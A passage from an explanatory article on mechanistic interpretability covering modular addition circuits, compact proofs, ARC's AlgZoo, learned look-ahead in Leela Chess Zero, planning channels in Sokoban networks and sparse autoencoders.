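3. Score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is highest when c is the right answer, and it is only a weighted sum of the two numbers from step 2, so the last table of weights can compute it.
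4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and pick the answer with the highest total.

With p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, the angles are 154.3 and 257.1 degrees. Step 2 gives

cos(A + B) = (−0.901 × −0.223) − (0.434 × −0.975) = 0.623

sin(A + B) = (0.434 × −0.223) + (−0.901 × −0.975) = 0.782

This is the point at 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1, which is the correct answer to 3 + 5 modulo 7. The scores are in the second column below. The other columns show what happens if the network also uses k = 2.

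| Answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but adding a second increases the right answer's lead from 0.377 to 1.599. Using more than one frequency matters more with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If the network weighted all five of its frequencies equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

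### Evidence from the weights, the activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first used a Fourier transform to break the lists of numbers in the embeddings into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They then looked at the table that turns neurons into scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its size. When they measured the activations along the direction for the cosine at frequency 14, they got approximately

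44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B

The formula in step 2 requires the two coefficients to be equal and opposite, and they very nearly are. We can therefore interpret the number in this direction as about 44 times the cosine of the summed angle at frequency 14. This interpretation accounts for 93 per cent of the number's variation, and those for the other nine directions account for between 93 and 98 per cent.

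Single neurons are harder to interpret. A formula built from the cosines and sines of a and b at one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, but the cosine of the summed angle appears only when the last table combines many neurons, much as the toy networks stored features as directions.

The attention layer does part of the multiplication. In two of its four parallel heads, both the attention weights and the information they multiply rise and fall as a wave. The other two heads seem only to make the embeddings larger.

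To test whether the network depends on all this, the researchers ablated (removed or replaced) parts of it. They measured the damage by the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Before ablation, the loss was about 0.00000024.

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent.
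- Keeping only the ten directions between the neurons and the scores halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability.
- Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by just 3 per cent.

These results are strong evidence that the procedure is necessary and nearly sufficient for the network's performance. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same procedure with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

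Knowing the procedure also let Nanda and colleagues watch it form. During training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The network had memorised its examples after 1,400 passes. The circular procedure then grew until about pass 9,400, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution. The researchers still could not predict when the improvement would come.

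### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the Clock and trained similar networks to add modulo 59 to see whether they would learn it too. A standard one-layer transformer learned the Clock. A version with constant attention weights, in which attention could no longer multiply the inputs, added just as accurately but used a different procedure, which the researchers called the Pizza.

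The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between a and b. In the example with p = 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is at an angle of 205.7 degrees. Twice that is 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 degrees after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines are shaped like slices of pizza.

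To double an angle t, the network can use the rough approximation

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

This needs only absolute values, and ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is the absolute value of z. The difference network for XOR used the same trick. (The trained networks combine more terms than this.) The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on the difference between the inputs, and it equals the midpoint's distance from the centre:

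| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 205.7° | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 205.7° | 1 | 0.623 |
| 2 + 6 | 25.7° | 1 | 0.223 |

If two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, and the Pizza cannot use it to identify the right line. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close. According to the formula, a Pizza network should therefore be weak on sums where a and b differ by particular amounts.

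Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by cutting the embeddings down to a single circle. The Pizza network then got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, because each circle works well for some pairs that the others handle badly. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference, and it was perfect with three circles.

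In the single-circle tests, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75 per cent, even though the network did not use the Clock procedure. Such percentages, including those in the original study, are therefore harder to interpret than they look, though that study's ablations provide separate support.

A network can therefore add perfectly without using the method Nanda and colleagues found in theirs, though this doesn't refute their finding. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between normal and constant, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the Clock and the Pizza. Networks with stronger attention tended to use the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to do so. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

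Many networks did neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the researchers' test for circles. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. They also weakened attention in many of the networks, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary transformers. Still, the well-understood cases seem to be a minority even for this simple task.

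### Attempts at a common description

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza procedures are the same at a more abstract level, because both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 23 is the only whole number below 35 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7.

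In one of Zhong's Pizza networks, a group of neurons works at frequency 15. Since 59 ÷ 15 is about 4, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers 4 above and below it. This group therefore favours answers roughly 4 apart. Groups with other spacings favour other sets, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour. Clock networks show the same pattern.

The common description seems right, but it covers both kinds of network by leaving out how each group of neurons does its part. Someone who knew only this description could not predict that a damaged Pizza network would fail on opposite numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) is more cautious about the distinction. It describes the two kinds of transformer only as "claimed to learn" Clocks and Pizzas, and compares them with networks that have no attention. *On the Mechanism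 and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how training produces neurons with a single frequency.

How hard a network is to interpret can depend on how its numbers are described. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113 and found that it turns multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms, which are exponents in modular arithmetic. Earlier work suggested that networks multiplying modulo a prime use all frequencies at once, which would make them much harder to interpret. The paper attributes that impression to using the wrong kind of Fourier transform.

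Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so the logarithm of 2 is 2 and the logarithm of 6 is 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the logarithms to get 5 and take the fifth power in the list, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7. When the researchers put the numbers in order of their logarithms, the frequencies were as sparse as they are for addition, though the same weights had looked unreadable to people who arranged them in the usual order.

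### Judging an explanation by the proof it allows

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm. That is fair, but it is less clear that they fully explained the network. Their formulas fit 79 of the neurons less well, and the loss fell by 77 per cent when they kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that the procedure needs. Their explanation therefore describes a slightly better network than the one they trained, and leaves the trained network's extra errors mostly unexplained.

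One way to measure what an explanation leaves out is to see what can be proved from it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), on an even simpler task than modular addition. They trained 151 small transformers, with attention but no ReLU neurons, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

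The network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 20, 50, 47 and 3, it gives 50 about 41 times as much attention as 47, so it outputs 50.

A proof here is a calculation on the weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy. Anyone can get the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million inputs, but this requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shorter calculation. Wherever it leaves something open, the proof has to assume the worst. Gross and colleagues built 102 kinds of proof, and these three show the pattern:

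| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The middle proof works because attention takes a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, if the network is right whenever the remaining places all hold the same smaller number, whichever number that is, it is also right when they hold a mixture of smaller numbers. This proof requires only general knowledge of how the network's parts fit together. The shortest proof also relies on attention increasing with a number's size in nearly the same way for every input, and it loses accuracy wherever the real weights depart from that rule.

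Gross and colleagues found that proofs which used more understanding of the network tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, they found that the guarantee was usually better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Explanations therefore score well on this measure when they are both simple and accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for this reason as a test of mechanistic explanations produced by any method.

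By this standard, even the explanation "attend to the largest number and copy it" is incomplete, because it guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy for networks that are almost always right. The researchers couldn't find a short proof that the copying works, partly, they think, because they don't understand how the weights produce it.

Small errors also weakened the proofs. The attention weights come from several tables multiplied together. When the researchers simplified each table separately, the errors were small in practice, but a proof had to allow for them combining in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could be reliable even if no one could give a short proof of it, and the standard would be too strict for many uses.

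### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, released *AlgZoo*, a set of test networks much smaller than the modular addition network. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and were trained on four families of simple tasks. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and use the same weights at every step.

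ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Their status was as follows:

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The smallest network has two neurons. ARC's analysis led to a version with hand-chosen weights that is always right. After it reads x₀ and x₁, its neurons hold

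ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

These are the same two neurons as in the difference network for XOR. If the input is 3 and then 5, their values are 2 and 0, and the network correctly outputs that the smaller number came first. The trained network works in nearly the same way, but in some cases its weights on the two inputs differ slightly, by about one part in 2,048. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

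ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of a network's performance that someone deduces from its structure rather than by trying examples. ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting surprises in bits. A weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its sign adds one bit. For the smallest network, the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, four comparisons add 4, and two close matches between weights add 22, for a total of 40. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network. ARC thinks 40 is plausibly small enough.

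This standard rules out explanations that are only a long list of checks. ARC went through the smallest network case by case, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For longer sequences, the list would contain far more surprise than the weights. The million cases in the Pythagorean proof would probably not count as an explanation either.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC can describe some of the 16 neurons. After the network has read 4, 7 and 9, one neuron holds roughly 7, the largest number before the latest, and another holds 2, the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more neurons follow similar rules, but most of the remaining 11 have dense connections that ARC has not explained. ARC used the idea behind the neurons it could describe to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which does the task with 99 per cent accuracy. This shows that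 ARC understands the task well, but most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one.

The modular addition network has several hundred times as many parameters as the smaller network, so size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain. Its weights repeat a few waves, and a short formula describes most of them. ARC hasn't found anything comparable in the smaller network. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate that network's accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. However, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that does better than random sampling for wide networks whose weights are still random.

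## Leela Chess Zero and a Sokoban player: look-ahead found inside networks

People wrote the search in Deep Blue and Stockfish, and anyone can find it in the code. Some neural networks play well without a separate search program. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, so a player can run it once and make the move with the highest probability. A bot that does this with the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, far beyond most amateurs. Such a network may have learned a huge collection of rules of thumb, but it may also have learned to work out future moves, which would be a kind of search that nobody wrote.

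### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In real games, both engines combine a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores lines of play, mostly the promising ones. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero's network without the search to find out whether its activations were related to the concepts that human players use.

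They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. For example, one concept equals 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts, such as mobility, king safety and threats, from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 more. They then used positions from human games to train linear probes to predict each concept from the 16,384 activations at each layer.

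The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the network's input. This comparison matters because a network can't add to the information about a position in its input, only make it easier to extract. An encrypted photograph, for instance, may contain everything the original does, but nobody can see what is in it. But the predictions tended to be incomplete, so the network's version of a concept may differ from Stockfish's.

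McGrath and colleagues say their probes measure correlation, not causation, so the network may compute king safety without using it. Most of these concepts also describe the current position. A network could use all of them and still be only a better version of Deep Blue's evaluation function, with no search inside it.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't already have. They taught some to four grandmasters through example positions, and the grandmasters got better at solving similar positions. The study is small, but it suggests that people can learn some of what the network has learned, even if they can't read its activations.

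### A future move inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for representations of future moves in Leela's policy network. The version they used is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. At every layer, it has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each word. The final score of a move depends only on the lists for the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that Leela might also store information about *future* moves in the lists for those moves' squares.

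In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting both players' moves, the rook move is the third. If Leela chooses the knight move because it leads to the rook move, the activations on h4 should affect the choice, even though the knight doesn't move to h4.

A player doesn't need to look ahead in every position, so the researchers selected puzzles where looking ahead was likely to matter. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation of at least three moves. They discarded any puzzle where a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, assigned a probability above 10 per cent to any of the winning side's moves, because rules of thumb might be enough to find that move. They also required Leela to assign at least 50 per cent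 to each of these moves, and the weaker network to assign at least 50 per cent to the opponent's reply. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that made Leela reject the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and patched in activations from the changed position, one square and one layer at a time.

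They measured the damage in log odds. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers took the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37. This comparison is demanding because it uses the largest of about 61 effects in each puzzle.

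The important square also changed from layer to layer. In the early layers, patching the square that differed between the two positions did the most damage. In the middle layers, the square of the third move became important, and in the last layers, the square of the first move. In the example, information seems to travel from h4 to g6.

The researchers found a part of the network that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Leela has 360 attention heads, which copy information between squares, and patching one of them, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than patching any other. For each position, this head computes a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest weight was the one from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds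 of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 is probably only part of the mechanism.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In puzzles where the line continued after the third move, the researchers blocked information leaving that move's destination square, but only in the heads matching the piece that moved there. For example, if a rook moved to h4, they blocked the information that the rook heads carried out of h4. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

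Finally, they trained a probe to find the square of the third move, given the square of the first. It was right in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. The patching results make it likely that Leela also uses this information.

The evidence is weaker for positions where the first two moves land on different squares. Most of the effects were much smaller in those positions, and L12H12 may do something else there. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection.

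The square of the opponent's reply also mattered much less than the square of the third move. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suggest the reply was usually obvious. The reply's smaller effect makes it harder to compare Leela with a minimax program, where the opponent's best reply determines the value of every move.

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead, but not that it searches. They use "look-ahead" for following one line of play and "search" for comparing several, and they did not test whether Leela compares lines. They also acknowledge that they have no precise description of how the look-ahead works, that they studied unusually complex positions, and that looking ahead may be more useful in chess than in other tasks.

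### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same version of Leela but examined moves further ahead. Patching the square of the fifth move often affected Leela's choice of first move. Probes also identified the seventh move slightly better than they did on a random network, though their accuracy was low. L12H12 seems to carry information back from these later moves too, so the same mechanism may work for moves at several distances.

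The mechanism depends heavily on the kind of position, whereas a minimax program applies the same rule to every position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head L12H12 was most important when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move landed elsewhere. Two other heads mattered more when all three moves landed on the same square, and no single head had a strong effect when all three landed on different squares. L12H12 was also more important in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in longer puzzles without checkmate.

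Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves, A and B. Patching the square of B's third move often made A more likely, and patching the square of A's third move often made B more likely. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines of play.

The result suggests that Leela looks ahead along both lines, but Leela may not compare them the way a search program does. The probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of B's first move raises the probabilities of the others. L12H12 also seemed to handle the two lines separately. The network could be scoring each first move independently and comparing them only when it turns the scores into probabilities. Cruz admits that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

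### Correct solutions that Leela doesn't play

Even if look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined what Leela would play if it stopped partway through. They used a method called the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and passes the activations straight to the part of the network that scores moves. In a tournament between these shortened networks, playing strength rose from 351 Elo with no layers to 1,670 with all but the last layer, and 2,268 for the full network.

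The full network is the strongest, but it fails some puzzles that its earlier layers solve. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead.

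The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these positions to test whether look-ahead fails in them. Patching the square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than before. A probe could find the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In one position, Leela could force mate with its second move but gave the correct first move a probability of only 5.8 per cent. This fell to 1.0 per cent when the researchers removed the single weight in L12H12 that carries information back from the third move, so look-ahead was still supporting the right move, but something else outweighed it.

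The researchers suspected that the late layers prefer safe play. To test this, they used terms from the old Stockfish evaluation and worked out how much each term would change, on average, if Leela picked its move at random according to the probabilities at a given layer. Suppose that one move improves the player's king safety by 10 and another reduces it by 40. If a layer gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, the average change is

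0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5

If a later layer gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the average is +5, so that layer puts more weight on a safe king. Leela's late layers did shift in this direction, giving more weight to moves that protected Leela's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network by adding a fixed direction to its activations. The most successful direction, applied just before the last layer, made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 it had previously got wrong, but failed on 129 it had previously solved.

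This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the problem, but that preference may not fully explain it. Sacrifices are often the right moves in puzzles, so almost any change that makes Leela play more boldly might help. The same steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover earlier solutions. The researchers acknowledge that Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents, and that they don't know how the late layers implement the preference.

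The training goal doesn't seem to be the cause. Leela's policy network learns to predict how often a tree search visits each move. When the researchers ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the right answer, but the training data probably didn't include them. The preference for safety may be sensible in ordinary games but wrong in these rare ones. Deleting the last layer would weaken the network by about 600 Elo points.

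### From a mechanism to a prediction

In the forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a wrong move even though its look-ahead has found a forced mate. Someone who knew about L12H12 could wrongly predict that Leela will play the mate, and someone who saw only the move could wrongly conclude that Leela hadn't found it.

The original experiments could not have revealed this. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved, and they tested whether damaging the look-ahead would spoil a correct answer. This tested whether the look-ahead was necessary in those positions, not whether it was sufficient to determine the move. Nanda and colleagues did test sufficiency in the modular addition network, by removing everything except the five frequencies. Without such a test, researchers can't rule out that another part of the network overrides a mechanism, even one that is real and important.

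Deep Blue also once failed to play the move its search had found, but its builders could recognise this as a bug because they knew the search was supposed to determine the move. Nobody specified which part of Leela should determine its move, and its last layer improves far more moves than it makes worse. To predict Leela's play, a researcher would need to know when look-ahead outweighs the other influences on its move, and nobody has a rule for that yet.

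### A plan drawn on the board

Researchers have described the mechanism in more detail in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. Planning is simpler than in chess because there is no opponent.

The networks have a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The networks learn by trial and error, without a search or an explicit model of what their moves do. They have three layers and run the full set three times before each move, keeping their activations from one run to the next. Each layer holds a list of 32 activations for every square of the board. The activations at the same position in every list form a channel, which is a grid with one number per square.

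Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the player would next push a box off it and the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe had only 160 weights, one for each combination of 32 activations and five possible answers, but did far better than a probe given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

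The arrows also changed in ways that looked like planning. They extended forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and when a route hit a problem, a longer one sometimes replaced it. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions improved as the network kept running.

To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route, and the direction for the correct first step at the start of the long route. Doing this at the last layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Adding random directions of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

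Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of the same design and found that they could read the plan without a probe. In some channels, a high activation on a square means that if a box gets there, the player will push it in a particular direction, such as right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand:

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
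|---|---|
| A box's path in one direction | 20 |
| The player's path in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in several directions | 29 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

The researchers tested the labels in two ways. First, they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous run, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Second, they edited activations to make the player choose a different move. Editing the box and player path channels worked 88.1 per cent of the time. Editing the box channels alone worked slightly better than using a probe's directions, and editing the player channels alone worked much better. The researchers think the probes also picked up channels that merely correlate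 with the plan.

The labels are still approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reproduce each channel from the contents of the board and the moves the network went on to make. The correlation was 0.66 for the box channels, 0.48 for those that combine several directions, and 0.40 for those with no label. They treat these figures as minimums because a channel can also contain plans the network later drops. Even so, the unlabelled channels don't seem very different from some of the labelled ones.

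### How the plan grows and shrinks

Between runs, the network updates each activation by applying a small table of weights, called a kernel, to the surrounding squares. Researchers can interpret many of these weights because they can interpret the channels. For example, a kernel in the "right" channel may copy activation from one square to the next one on the right, where a box goes when the player pushes it right.

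An idealised corridor shows how this works. It has six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The player has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

1. The network recognises the box and the target, and switches on squares 1 and 5 in the "right" channel.
2. One kernel extends the plan forwards from square 1 to square 2, and another extends it backwards from square 5 to square 4.
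3. The two ends meet at square 3.

Extending the plan only from the box would have taken five steps instead of three. Other kernels let the plan turn a corner by copying activation between channels, for example from "right" to "down". Their weights are smaller, so the plan tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Walls, targets and boxes produce negative activations that stop the plan from growing further.

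The same kernels can also remove a plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a path runs through squares A, B and C into a wall. The path squares start at 1 and the wall stays at −3. At each step, every path square takes the average of its own value and the value of the next square along:

| Step | A | B | C | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
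| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −3 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −1.75 | −2.75 | −3 |

If another direction at A has an activation of 0.4, it overtakes the blocked one at step 4. The real network does something similar. In one level, when Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations near a wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that went through the wall.

When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left. The researchers showed this in a level with two equally good routes, down and then right, or right and then down. Normally one route quickly suppressed the other, but when the researchers removed the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

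This competition would cause a problem if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids this by keeping the later push in separate, long-term channels. Once the first box has passed, the network transfers the later push to the short-term channels, where it can affect the next move.

Knowing all this allowed the researchers to change the network's behaviour on purpose. It had trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares and had trouble keeping long plans active. They multiplied the weights that extend plans by 1.4, and the network solved a level of 40 × 40. (They had to replace its final stage, which fits only the original board size, with a small probe that reads off the next move.)

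### Where it matches a search program

In an appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues list four things that a search algorithm needs. Here they are in a typical search program and in the Sokoban network:

| Part | Search program | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| States | Complete positions | Directions marked on squares of one board |
| Effects of moves | Rules in the code | Kernels that shift activation by one square, with negative signals at obstacles |
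| What to explore first | Move ordering and pruning rules | Straight ahead before turning |
| How to choose | A score for each line | The strongest activation on a square |

It seems reasonable to call this process a search, because the network extends possible plans, drops those that fail and chooses among the rest before it acts. Like Deep Blue, it also performs better with more time. When it processed the first position ten times before moving, the share of levels it solved rose by 4.7 per cent.

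The first row of the table shows what is probably the biggest difference. A conventional Sokoban program might store where every box and the player would be after each push, and examine these positions one at a time. The network represents the plans for all the boxes on one board and extends them at the same time. This saves a lot of work, but there is no guarantee like the one for alpha-beta.

The network tends to choose the shorter path because that path joins up first and then suppresses competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths. A program that calculated both lengths would still choose the shorter one, regardless of which it found first. Longer paths don't have lower activations in the network, even though it lost 0.1 points for every step during training. The weights also slightly favour some directions over others, which settles ties.

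Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They regard the activations in the path channels as a learned measure of how good each push is. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but this description is more debatable, since the activations don't track the reward and the preference for short paths comes from timing. Unlike an ordinary route-finding program, these channels don't hold a number representing the length of a path.

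## Language models: partial maps of large networks

Taufeeque and colleagues could label most of the Sokoban network's channels by inspecting them. Inspection works less well for language models, because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably as a result of superposition. Researchers have therefore trained extra networks that split a model's activations into units that are easier to describe.

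### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known of these extra networks is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations x at one place in a language model, turns it into a much longer list f that is mostly zeros, and tries to rebuild x from f:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

copy of x = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Unit i reads the activations with its own weights eᵢ and offset bᵢ, and adds fᵢ times the direction dᵢ to the copy. The list c is a fixed starting point. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the autoencoder to lower this loss over a large amount of text:

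loss = |x − copy|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + ...)

The first part penalises errors in the copy. The rest penalises activity, with a strength set by λ, so a unit should switch on only if it reduces the error penalty by more than it adds to the activity penalty. Multiplying by the length |dᵢ| prevents training from lowering the activity penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions.

In the earlier example, the activations of neurons A and B were (1, 0) for a dog, (1, 1) for a bridge and (0, 1) for a spoon. If λ is 0.1, an autoencoder that merely copies the two neurons has a penalty of 0.1 for a dog and 0.2 for a bridge. If it also has a unit with the direction (1, 1), it can reproduce the bridge's activations with that unit alone, which lowers the penalty to 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. Training therefore favours a separate unit for bridges, even though neither neuron stands for bridges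 and the autoencoder was given no labels.

Researchers still have to find out what each unit responds to. They collect passages of text that activate the unit strongly or weakly, and look at which words the unit makes the model more likely to produce. Then they write a short label or have a language model write one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Either way, a label based on example passages is evidence only of correlation.

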